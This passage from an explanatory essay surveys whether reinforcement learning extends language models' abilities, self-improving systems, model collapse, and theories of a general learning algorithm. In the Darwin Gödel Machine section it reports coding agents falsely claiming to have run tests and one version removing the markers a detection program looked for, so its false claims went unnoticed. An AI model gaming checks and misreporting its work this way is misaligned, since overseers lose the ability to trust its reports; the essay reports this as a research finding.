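With enough attempts, a model might reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution had valid reasoning. Programming tasks, which are very hard to pass by guessing, gave similar results. Yue and colleagues also argued that the base models were already likely to write the solutions the RL models produced. They measured this directly on only two competition problems, so this evidence is much weaker than the pass@k results.

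### Longer training and more attempts

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training or better exploration would change the result. The following month, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They reported that the trained model could solve some puzzles that the starting model couldn't, no matter how many attempts it had.

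In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL models with the starting model question by question, allowing at least 1,024 attempts at each. A later version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model could not, but failed 175 that the starting model had solved. Both solved another 2,388. Chance can decide whether a model solves a question it rarely gets right, but chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain why the losses outnumber the gains.

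Of the 48 gains, 39 came from outside mathematics. This slightly supports the ProRL team's view that RL can add more in subjects where the starting model has had less training. But the model also lost 113 questions outside mathematics. Many of its most impressive improvements were in reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, the starting model succeeded on 12% of single attempts and an earlier version of the trained model on 96%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

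ProRL's progress levelled off after about 3,000 steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted it by having the model make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. When RL changes the probabilities of the answers it has sampled, the probabilities of the others change too, so a rare correct answer can become rarer if the attempts miss it. An answer with a probability of 1% has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 attempts but only about a 0.6% chance in 512. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from making too few attempts, not from RL itself. Yue and colleagues found only a slight improvement when they went from 8 attempts to 32, so the number may have to be very large.

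### The evidence from 2026

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, blame much of the loss on practising problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem one time in eight has a pass@256 of almost exactly 100% on it, so further practice can't raise that figure but can make other solutions less likely. The researchers trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen mathematics model on about 7,500 problems, going through the set 20 times. Between the fifth and twentieth rounds, average pass@1 on two test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

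During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But it stopped solving a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell. This weakens the argument of Yue and colleagues, since a lower total doesn't show that the model learned nothing new. Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on problems the model had rarely or never solved, counting failures as −1 so that the model could still learn from them. Pass@256 equalled or exceeded the base model's on all four test sets. The gain was under half a point on three of them, and the ten-point gain on the fourth, the AIME 2025 competition, was only three problems out of 30.

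Cai and colleagues got larger gains by adding help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, trained it on the teacher's worked solutions and then used RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. After the new training, the models could solve 226 of the 538 problems they had failed in total, but they failed 38 they had solved before. These results show that a small amount of guidance can extend what a model can do, but not that RL can do so alone, because the teacher supplied solutions the models hadn't found.

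Several other studies agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing the most likely token, solved only after RL. The original model solved all of them within 64 random attempts, although longer RL modestly improved reasoning further. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL raised a 14-billion-weight model's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed a model's output probabilities but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally.

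*KARL* (2026) reports a better result for an agent that carries out tasks in many steps. After three rounds of RL, the agent's best result from two attempts beat the starting model's best from sixteen. The agent also solved some training tasks that the starting model had failed sixteen times. This may mean that agents gain more from RL than models that answer in one go, but the starting model might still overtake the agent if both were given more attempts. In Yue and colleagues' tests, the base model often needed far more than sixteen attempts to overtake the RL-trained model.

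*Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment in which researchers taught models to solve artificial problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or either way. RL helped the models taught only one method to solve longer problems, but their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning and 50% for backward reasoning. The model taught both did better because it learned through RL which to use, but RL didn't produce a new method in this experiment.

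Greater reliability can still look very much like a new ability. In the earlier example of a twenty-step task, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds 36% of the time. If the same model got each step right only 60% of the time before RL, it would have succeeded about once in 27,000 attempts, so even its pass@256 would have been below 1%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes this argument and counts the result as a new capability, even though RL may have added no new knowledge.

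That is a reasonable use of the word if general intelligence means being able to carry out tasks. If it also requires methods that nobody taught the model, there is much less evidence that RL provides them. Most of these experiments used small open models and a narrow set of mathematics and coding tasks, so they are a poor guide to how much the leading companies gain from RL on a much larger scale.

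### Models that write their own lessons

RL needs problems as well as a checker, and people usually supply the problems. In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced Absolute Zero, in which a language model sets problems for itself. It writes a short Python program and an input, and a Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. For instance, it might see the program and the output and have to find an input that produces that output. The interpreter checks the answer.

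The model gets a reward of 1 for each right answer. For setting a problem, it gets 1 minus its average success rate on that problem, or nothing if it always fails or always succeeds. For example, it gets 0.75 for setting a problem it solves one time in four. This encourages the model to set problems that are hard but still possible. Absolute Zero started from a coding model with 7 billion weights and raised its average mathematics score by about 15 points and its average coding score by 5. The RL stage used no human-written problems, but the starting model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code. The interpreter also checks only whether an answer is right, not whether the problem was worth solving.

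A model could also write its own study material. Patel suggests giving a model a tool for fine-tuning itself and using RL to reward it for teaching itself well. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had already tried something similar in 2025 with SEAL, short for Self-Adapting Language Models. Their model reads a passage, writes notes on it and trains on the notes. It then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. RL makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that improve its answers.

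After training on the passages alone, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model answered 33.5% of the questions. Adding its own notes to the training raised this to 39.7%, and to 47.0% after RL had improved the notes. Using notes by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, gave 46.3%. SEAL's check is a set of questions with known answers that people had written for these passages. An employee learning a new job wouldn't have such a set. The model also got worse at questions about earlier passages as it trained on new ones, so SEAL does not yet provide continual learning.

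The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent proposes a change to its own code, and the new version attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive. The system chooses which versions to modify next from the whole archive, not only from the best scorers, so a weak version can lead to a strong one several steps later.

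Over 80 rounds, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second test covering several programming languages. The language model's weights never changed. The gains came from better editing tools and procedures such as making several attempts and choosing between them. Programming scores are a sensible check for a coding agent because rewriting an agent is itself programming.

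Zhang and colleagues also saw their system exploit a check that was easy to fool. Some agents had claimed to run software tests that they never ran, so the researchers asked the system to fix this. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection program looked for, so it kept making false claims that the program could no longer find.

### When training on model output makes a model worse

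Repeatedly training a model on its own output, without a check on that output, can damage the model, which researchers call model collapse. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. A second model trained only on those documents would then have no way to learn it, and neither would any model trained on the second one's output. Rare facts and phrases disappear first, while mistakes can build up from one model to the next.

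Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with a small language model first trained on Wikipedia articles. They trained each later version on text generated by the one before. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept 10% of the original text in each round, the model got only slightly worse.

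Developers don't normally throw away their human text, so this experiment is harsher than ordinary practice. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared the two situations in 2024. In a simple statistical model, if each generation's data replaces the last, the error after n generations is n times the error after the first. If the new data is added to everything that came before, the error is at most

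1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

times as large. After ten generations, that is 10 times the first error with replacement but at most 1.55 times with accumulation. However many generations follow, the second figure never goes above about 1.64. Small language models showed the same contrast.

Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but a checker can make the model better. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and trains on all its attempts, it will on average still solve it 10% of the time. If it trains only on the attempts that pass, it learns to solve the problem more often, because the checker has added information about which attempts were right. But a checker doesn't preserve variety. A proof checker would accept a thousand proofs that all used the same trick, and a model trained on them might stop using other methods. The falling pass@256 scores suggest that this happens in RL.

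### Does human text trap later learning?

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) object to starting with human text. In *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, they argue that next-token prediction encourages a model to rely on surface patterns. For example, a model that reads "5+3=8; 2+1=3" may learn that an equals sign follows the second number without learning to add. They suspect that this puts models in a local minimum, where every small change makes the model worse even though a much better state exists further away. RL makes small changes, so it might never get the model out.

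To show how fragile the models' reasoning was, researchers gave them easy tasks, such as sorting five items, in two obscure programming languages. Average accuracy was 12% in one and 29% in the other. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. OpenAI's o1, which was trained first on text and then with RL, did best by a wide margin. This fits the middle view better than the idea of a trap.

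Their most direct test used Go on a small 9-by-9 board. One program learned by RL from the start. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players, then switched to RL with a penalty for moving away from the style it had learned by imitation. Developers often train language models with such a penalty to keep them from producing nonsense that earns a high reward. The self-taught program won 66% of games against the other when the penalty was weak and 92% when it was strong.

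A simplified case shows why the penalty matters. With a penalty of strength β, the best the program can do is to choose each move with a probability proportional to

original probability × e^(reward/β)

Suppose the imitator gives a winning move a probability of 1% and a losing move 99%, and winning earns a reward of 1. RL can raise the winning move's probability only to about 7% if the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, but to over 99% if β is 0.1. So the penalty is what keeps the program stuck in the first case, since the same human games do almost no harm in the second. Han and colleagues accept that without the penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could end up equally good at Go.

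They think language models need the penalty to avoid producing gibberish, but that is too strong when the reward comes from an exact checker. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trained models without it, and the models' mathematics scores still improved. ProRL kept the penalty but periodically measured it against a more recent version of the model instead of the original, which let the model move further from the original over time. The narrowing in pass@k also occurred without the penalty, so it must have other causes.

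Han and colleagues also trained a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles. It scored 89% on the test questions before this training and 93% after RL alone. When they first fine-tuned it on answers without reasoning and then used RL, it scored 100% on the training questions but only 80% on the test. It had learned to answer immediately, so it no longer wrote out the reasoning that RL could have improved.

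This is good evidence against fine-tuning on answers without reasoning, and it gives some support to the K2 Team's choice to do RL before fine-tuning. But both versions started from a model already trained on text, and the better one followed the middle view's order of text, then RL. Imitation also doesn't always narrow a model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on a large set of mathematics problems and trained a second copy by RL on the same set. On Minerva, the RL copy scored higher with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned copy solved more problems with 256 attempts (66.9% against 55.2%).

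A fair test of the trap would compare a model trained first on text and then with RL to one trained with RL from the start. Han and colleagues didn't try this with language, because a model choosing at random among about 40,000 tokens would almost never earn a reward. They propose starting with artificial tasks that use far fewer symbols and gradually moving towards ordinary language. They acknowledge that the early tasks could be too narrow to teach reasoning that carries over, in which case the designers' choice of tasks would limit the model much as Han and colleagues fear human text does.

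## Is there one general learning algorithm?

Sutton, Silver and the developers of language models disagree about what a system should learn from, but they all expect a fairly simple learning method to produce a wide range of abilities. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos went further in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm*, proposing that a single algorithm could derive all knowledge if it had enough data. He divided machine learning into five schools, based on logical rules, neural networks, simulated evolution, probability and analogy. He thought each school had part of the answer.

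Mathematicians have defined a general learning algorithm that would work in principle, though no computer could run it. Some researchers think the human brain runs one that nobody has identified yet. Others think training already builds one inside large neural networks. The answer matters for forecasts because somebody could suddenly discover a single short algorithm.

### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff worked out how an ideal learner would predict a sequence. The learner considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives each one a weight of

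2^−(length of the program in bits)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, just as it halves the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. For a particular 10-bit program, that chance is 2^−10.

Suppose the data is 010101 and, for simplicity, only three programs produce it. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, a 14-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s, and a 15-bit program prints 0101010 and then only 0s. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 2 to 1. The 10-bit and 15-bit programs both print 0 next, so the learner gives 0 a probability of 33/35, or about 94%. If the next bit is 0, that rules out the 14-bit program and raises the probability the learner gives the repeating pattern from 32/35, or about 91%, to 32/33, or about 97%.

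The full calculation includes infinitely many programs. Let M(x) be the total weight of all programs whose output begins with x. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) sets out, the weight the learner gives to y coming next is

M(xy) / M(x)

If a program of K bits describes the process that generates the data, M includes that program with a weight of 2^−K. Over the whole sequence, the learner's expected penalty is therefore at most K bits more than that of a predictor given the true process from the start. If K is 1,000 and the sequence has a million symbols, the extra penalty is at most 0.001 bits per symbol on average. This bound assumes only that some program could have generated the data.

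### Why nobody can run it

To calculate M exactly, a computer would have to determine what every program will print. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop, and calculating M runs into the same difficulty. A program that has printed nothing for a year might print the right data tomorrow or run for ever without printing anything. A computer can approach M from below by running more programs for longer and adding up the weights of those that match, but it can't calculate how much weight is still missing.

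Limiting the length and running time of the programs makes the calculation possible but still hopelessly slow. There are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits (about 12 characters of text). A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

The result also depends on the programming language, because a pattern that takes one command in one language may take a page in another. Switching languages changes the length of the shortest program for any data by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. This difference is negligible for a library of books but can dominate the result for a short string.

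Silver's flat-Earth argument applies here too, since even a computer that could run Solomonoff induction would know only what its data implied.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Critics of general learning algorithms often cite a theorem that David Wolpert published in 1996. It says that, averaged over all possible patterns, every learning method does equally well on cases it hasn't seen. For example, if every possible continuation of 010101 is equally likely, the next digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so a learner will be right half the time whether it predicts 0, predicts 1 or tosses a coin.

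Every learner therefore needs some assumption about the world. Solomonoff's learner assumes that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. But one method could still work well on nearly everything people care about, because the theorem assumes that all patterns are equally likely, and a world like that would have almost no order in it. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of 1,000 bits can be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string. Photographs, speech and text are far more orderly than a typical string of this kind. The theorem also gives no reason to think that vision and language need different algorithms, since the same assumptions might suit both.

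### Is the cortex uniform?

The human brain is the best evidence that a general learner can be practical. The cerebral cortex, its folded outer layer, does much of the work of seeing, hearing, planning and using language. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle found that neurons in a narrow vertical column of cortex tend to respond to similar inputs. He later proposed that all regions of the cortex perform the same basic computation and differ mainly in their connections. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, the AI and neuroscience writer Jacob Cannell traces the "one learning algorithm" hypothesis to Mountcastle's work.

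In experiments published in 2000, Mriganka Sur and colleagues tested how far one brain region could take over another's work by operating on newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. Many neurons there came to respond to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. When signals from a light reached only the rewired region, the ferrets responded to the light as something they saw. Their vision was blurrier than normal, and the neurons formed a less orderly map.

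These results suggest that the incoming signals largely determine what a region of cortex learns to do. They don't show that the regions start out identical. Neurons are much denser in the main visual area of monkeys than in other cortical areas, and one of the usual six layers is very thin in the motor cortex. Sight and hearing are also fairly similar problems, since both involve finding patterns in streams of sensory signals, so the ferret experiments are weaker evidence about whether the same tissue could learn to plan or reason.

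### A brain in a box in a basement

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a version of the old "brain in a box in a basement" scenario, in which a small team uses little computing power to build a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. Byrnes thinks the cortex is a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and explains most of human intelligence. He guesses that once somebody works out this algorithm, a single gaming graphics card could be enough to train and run a human-level system.

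Byrnes bases one of his arguments on the size of the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes at two bits each, while the brain has about 100 trillion connections. DNA can't list all those connections, so it must contain rules for growing a brain and for learning. Byrnes adds that evolution had little time to change the design after humans and chimpanzees separated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets.

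But the genome's 750 megabytes is a lot of space for a learning algorithm. Nanochat, a program by OpenAI founding member Andrej Karpathy, covers every stage of building a small chatbot in about 8,000 lines of code, well under a megabyte. The genome has room for hundreds of programs that size, so its length doesn't show that the brain relies on a single learning algorithm. Chimpanzees also have a cortex, so the difference between them and us must come partly from something else, such as brain size or culture. If the difference is mostly brain size, the comparison supports scaling at least as much as it supports the search for a new algorithm.

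Another objection is that if a far better method existed, somebody would already have found it. Byrnes concedes that people rarely overlook such profitable inventions for years, but mentions wheeled suitcases as an exception. One of his commenters pointed out that neuroscientists have studied the brain for a long time without finding its central algorithm, and saw no strong reason to expect a much better method within five or ten years if language models fall short. Another commenter answered that hardware has only recently become cheap enough. By a rough estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime. That much computation cost about $200,000 in 2025, so far more teams can now afford to try ideas at that scale.

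The cortex might also work much like a transformer. Karpathy takes this view in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025). He compares the transformer to cortical tissue because the transformer can learn from sound, video or text, and RL to the basal ganglia, which help the brain learn from reward. He sees no clear counterpart to the hippocampus, which people need to form lasting memories. On his account, developers already have a rough version of the brain's general learning part and should be looking for the other parts.

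### Many specialised parts

Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby see the mind as a collection of mechanisms that evolved to solve different problems, such as recognising faces, learning grammar and detecting cheats. If they are right, a copy of the cortex's learning algorithm would lack much of what makes people intelligent. Newborn animals provide some support for this view. Karpathy points out that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. He doubts that a single algorithm could learn everything from scratch, and says animals certainly don't learn that way, because evolution has prepared them.

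The psychologist Steven Pinker applies a similar idea to engineering. He asks why anyone would want a general intelligence when they could build the best possible driver, translator or protein-folding program, and why it should matter whether the best driver would also make a good babysitter. His argument was stronger when translation and programming needed separate systems. One language model now does both, and users value being able to switch between tasks. A set of specialised programs also falls short of general intelligence as defined here, unless something can produce a new specialist when an unanticipated task comes up.

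A general learning method can produce specialised parts. For example, OpenAI's review-reading network developed a unit for sentiment, although it wasn't trained to detect sentiment. So finding specialised regions in an adult brain or a trained network doesn't show that they existed before learning began. The ferret experiments suggest that experience shapes many of these regions, though the zebra example suggests that it doesn't shape all of them.

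### Deep learning as the general method

Cannell thinks researchers have already found the general method in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. In *Magna Alta Doctrina*, he treats Solomonoff induction as the ideal and argues that a network can search a large set of programs without running them one at a time because its units share intermediate results. He calls this sharing deep factoring.

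A network might have 20 layers of a million units each, with every unit combining two units from the layer below. Written out in full, the formula for one unit in the top layer would have 2²⁰ inputs, or about a million. Calculating a million such formulas separately would take roughly a trillion steps. The network needs only about 20 million, because many units can reuse each result from a lower layer. Gradient descent can improve all these formulas together.

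This helps to explain why neural networks have done so much better than methods that test programs separately. But a million formulas are a tiny fraction of all the programs of that size, and training can search only those that fit the network's structure. Cannell accepts that the sample is biased and that deeper networks are harder to train, but thinks the trade-off is worthwhile. He predicts that any practical AGI will be based on something like deep learning. That prediction doesn't favour imitation over experience, since AlphaGo Zero was a deep network too. The scaling hypothesis also depends on text prediction giving such a network enough to learn from.

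### Learning inside the prompt

Training might produce a second learning algorithm that works inside the network while its weights stay fixed. In-context learning behaves like such an algorithm, and in 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed how it could work for linear regression, the simple case of fitting a line to points.

Suppose a prompt gives two examples, x = 1 with y = 3 and x = 2 with y = 6, and asks for y when x = 4. The rule is y = 3x, so the answer is 12. Gradient descent could start with y = wx and w = 0, then adjust w to reduce the mean squared error. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises w to 1.5, which gives an answer of 6. The second and third steps give 9 and 10.5, and later steps approach 12.

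A transformer can reach the same answers without changing its weights. It uses an operation called attention, which compares the current item with earlier ones and adds up information from them according to how well they match. If the match between two items is the product of their x values, one attention layer can calculate

0.1 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 6

This is exactly the answer after one step of gradient descent, and further layers can carry out further steps.

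Von Oswald and colleagues then checked whether training would produce this solution. They trained a simplified one-layer transformer on many regression problems, each with a different rule, so that it couldn't memorise one. Its predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent with the best step size. Deeper versions did better than ordinary gradient descent, apparently because they also learned to rescale the inputs between steps.

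The experiment shows that training can build a learning algorithm inside a network, but large language models may not use the same one. The experiment's simplified transformer left out part of the usual attention calculation and was trained only on regression problems. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues later found that reordering the examples in a prompt affected a real language model's answers differently than it would if the model were learning from those examples by gradient descent. Karpathy thinks in-context learning may involve something like gradient descent but says nobody knows.

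Patel suggests that models seem more intelligent within a prompt because they retain more of the prompt than of their training text. Llama 3's 70-billion-weight model has about 0.07 bits of storage in its weights for each training token, but uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in the prompt, about 35 million times as much. This ratio overstates the difference in what the model learns, because identifying one of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 possible tokens takes only 17 bits, and the rest of the 320 kilobytes holds the results of processing it. Still, Karpathy reasonably compares the weights to a hazy memory of a book read a year ago, and the prompt to having the book open.

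Byrnes discussed learned learning algorithms in an earlier essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. He accepted that GPT-3 learns in a sense, because its later layers can use what its earlier layers have computed, but doubted that this kind of learning would be enough. People change their understanding as they think, and each change affects what they think next. A model that writes out its reasoning can now do some of this within a prompt, but its weights don't change.

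### The cognitive core

Karpathy thinks pretraining fills a model with facts and, separately, builds the internal procedures that let the model learn from a prompt and solve problems. He wants to keep the procedures and remove most of the facts, leaving what he calls a "cognitive core". The core would detect when it lacked a fact and look it up.

He thinks the facts do harm as well as taking up space. While he was writing nanochat, coding models kept trying to replace his method of coordinating eight processors with the standard one, because it appeared so often in their training data. People are bad at memorising, and he regards this as an advantage because it forces them to look for patterns. His coding example could have a simpler explanation. The models may have failed to infer what he wanted, and removing their knowledge of the standard method wouldn't necessarily have fixed that.

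Karpathy guessed that in 20 years people could have a very productive conversation with a core of a billion weights. Leading models were about a thousand times larger when he made the guess, which he attributed to the internet junk they store. Better models could select better training text, and developers could then distil a large model into a small one. Patel asked why the core wouldn't be even smaller, since a model with 20 billion weights already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he said had over a trillion. Karpathy replied that a model needs some stored knowledge to think and can't look up everything.

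That reply weakens the idea of a core separate from knowledge. A doctor who had to look up "kidney" and "potassium" could hardly judge whether two drugs were safe together. Much of what looks like general reasoning may depend on such concepts, and nobody has yet shown how to remove a model's facts while keeping those concepts. The proposal is more convincing for rarely used facts, such as the birthdays of minor politicians.

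### Very small networks that solve puzzles

Two small networks from 2025 show how much problem-solving is possible with little stored knowledge. Both were tested on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Guan Wang and colleagues built the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million weights and reached about 40%. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million weights and reached about 45%, more than several large language models available at the time. It scored about 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

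The Tiny Recursive Model has two layers, which it uses repeatedly. It starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. It updates the notes several times using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes, then uses the notes to improve the draft. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. Reusing the layers gives it some of the benefits of a deep network without the extra weights.

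But these networks aren't general learners in the way a person is. Their makers trained them on thousands of altered copies of the puzzles, including the example pairs from the test puzzles, though not the test answers. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and found that an ordinary transformer of the same size did nearly as well. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the example pairs from the test puzzles, so much of its ability came from training on those particular puzzles.

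This is encouraging but limited evidence for Karpathy's proposal. A network with few weights can work out a rule when the puzzle contains everything relevant. But neither network can read a sentence. The method can learn several kinds of puzzle, but each trained network can solve only the kind it was trained on, so Sudoku required a separate round of training.

### Are language models Solomonoff predictors?

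Some theorists believe that large language models already approximate Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, start from the connection between prediction and compression. A model together with a compressed text amounts to a program that prints the text, so better prediction makes the program shorter and gives it more weight in Solomonoff's formula. They prove that the total weight of such programs is at most M.

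Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, reply that this doesn't show the total is close to M, because it leaves out every program that isn't built from the model. They also point out that next-token training rewards a model only for matching the probabilities in its training text, not for favouring short programs. They accept that a network might learn to favour them anyway, so they tested whether existing models do.

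The researchers used 177,591 small programs that print sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. Printing 1 forever takes 3.58 bits to specify, repeating 01 takes 6.17, and the most complicated rules take 20.43. With so few programs, a computer can calculate the Solomonoff-style prediction exactly. The researchers then gave sequences of digits to 26 versions of open language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion weights, and recorded the probabilities each assigned to the next digit.

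The main test compared each model with a simple predictor called the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which predicts each digit only from how often each digit has appeared so far. If a Solomonoff-style mixture includes this code with a weight of 0.10, it gives every sequence at least a tenth of the probability the code does. Its total penalty can then exceed the code's by at most log₂(10), or 3.32 bits, however long the sequence. On their worst 24-digit sequences, the best language model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median model 36.5 and the worst 128. Over 256 digits, the three models nearest the 3.32-bit limit levelled off about 7 to 13 bits behind the code, while three others kept falling further behind.

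This is good evidence that some of these models lack the guarantee that makes Solomonoff induction attractive, but the limit of 3.32 bits comes from the researchers' choice of 0.10 as the code's weight. A Solomonoff-style mixture that gave the code a weight of 1/1,024 could fall 10 bits behind it. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge this. The three models that levelled off may therefore have a weaker version of the guarantee.

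Zenil and colleagues counted only the probability a model gave to 0, 1 and 2, which for one model meant ignoring up to 83% of the total. On a separate measure of how closely the models followed the program-length weighting, one family seemed to improve with size and another to get worse. Putting a space after each digit changed some of these results considerably, so they draw no conclusion about scale. They also didn't test the largest models or let any model reason before answering. A system can be generally intelligent without matching Solomonoff's ideal, since people would presumably fail this test too.

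### The symbolic alternative

Zenil and colleagues think a self-improving system should build explicit models, such as programs or equations, and test what they imply. A program that prints successive even numbers fits the data 2, 4, 6, 8 and predicts 10, which the system can check. To find such programs, they propose running huge numbers of very short programs and counting how often each output appears, a technique Zenil helped develop. Related techniques extend the estimates to larger objects and measure how altering part of a program changes them.

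A small experiment compared this kind of search with a neural network on 48 sequences from a set of 11,250 rules. Each method saw the first 16 bits of a sequence and predicted the next 64. A small transformer trained only on those 16 bits got 54% of the predictions right, little better than chance. Averaging the predictions of every rule that fitted the data got 75%. The result mostly shows the value of a good list of possible explanations, because the rule-based method had a list that included the right answer, while the transformer had to learn everything from 16 bits.

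The experiment also gives some reason to doubt Solomonoff's preference for short programs. Weighting the rules by length lowered accuracy from 75% to 65%. A different estimate of simplicity identified the exact rule most often, in 37.5% of cases, so the best measure of simplicity depended on whether the goal was accuracy or finding the exact rule.

In a second experiment, the system added one bit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds. When it added its own predictions, its accuracy stayed at 54%. When it received true bits from random positions, its accuracy rose to 99%. When it instead received true bits from positions it chose, where its best candidate rules disagreed most, it reached 100% and found the right rule sooner. The last result supports choosing informative experiments, which any kind of learner could do.

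The symbolic alternative can include neural networks. Zenil and colleagues say that a neural network that builds and tests models in this way would meet their requirement, and they regard GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable as already partly symbolic. A language model that writes a program, runs it and corrects it after an error does much of what they ask for, so their criticism applies mainly to text prediction on its own.

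### Learning rules discovered by machine

Automated search might find the general algorithm, so people may not have to invent it. In his earlier essay, Byrnes argued that they would, because every well-known learning algorithm at the time had a human inventor. He thought automated search worked best for things that are complicated but quick to run, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms rest on simple principles but can take weeks to run, so testing millions of them would take too much computing time.

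In 2025, Junhyuk Oh, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published a learning rule that a machine had found. They had many agents play different video games while a second network received each agent's actions, predictions and rewards. This second network determined how the agents' behaviour and predictions should change. The researchers used gradient descent to adjust it so that the agents it trained would earn more reward. They made these adjustments while the agents were still learning, so they didn't have to wait weeks to judge each version of the rule.

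The resulting rule did better than the best human-designed rules, including MuZero's, on the 57 Atari games used to discover it. It also worked well on unseen games. Byrnes's generalisation therefore no longer holds for RL. People still designed the agents, chose the games and supplied gradient descent, so the machine found only one important part of a learning system.

The discovered rule is itself a neural network, so it didn't give the researchers a short formula for how learning works. Rules discovered using a larger and more varied set of environments did better on unfamiliar tasks. The no-free-lunch theorem would lead us to expect this, since a rule can only build in assumptions that suit the environments used to discover it. This kind of search could produce an increasingly general learner, but researchers would first need environments as varied as the work they wanted it to do.

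## Can a model trained on human work go beyond it?

A model trained to copy people may be able to do better than the best of them, because it copies many people at once. Without trial and error, it can average out their mistakes and combine knowledge that no single person had all of.

### Outvoting the mistakes

Suppose thousands of chess players each find the right move 60% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over four other moves. A model that learns to predict their play gives the right move a probability of 0.60 and each of the others 0.10. If it picks moves at random with those probabilities, it is right 60% of the time, like the players. If it always plays the most likely move, it is right every time, because the right move is the one most players choose.

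Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model uses its probabilities as they are. At lower temperatures, the software raises each probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. At 0.5, the right move in the example has a probability of 0.36/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01), or 90%. Close to zero, the model nearly always plays the likeliest move.

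Voting helps only if the players make different mistakes. In every row of this table, each player is right 60% of the time.

| Where the players go wrong | How often the likeliest move is right |
|---|---|
| In every position, 40% of them go wrong, each in a different way | 100% |
| In a quarter of positions all of them go wrong, and in the rest one in five does | 75% |
| In 40% of positions all of them make the same mistake, and in the rest nobody does | 60% |
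| In three-quarters of positions 53% of them make the same mistake, and in the rest nobody does | 25% |

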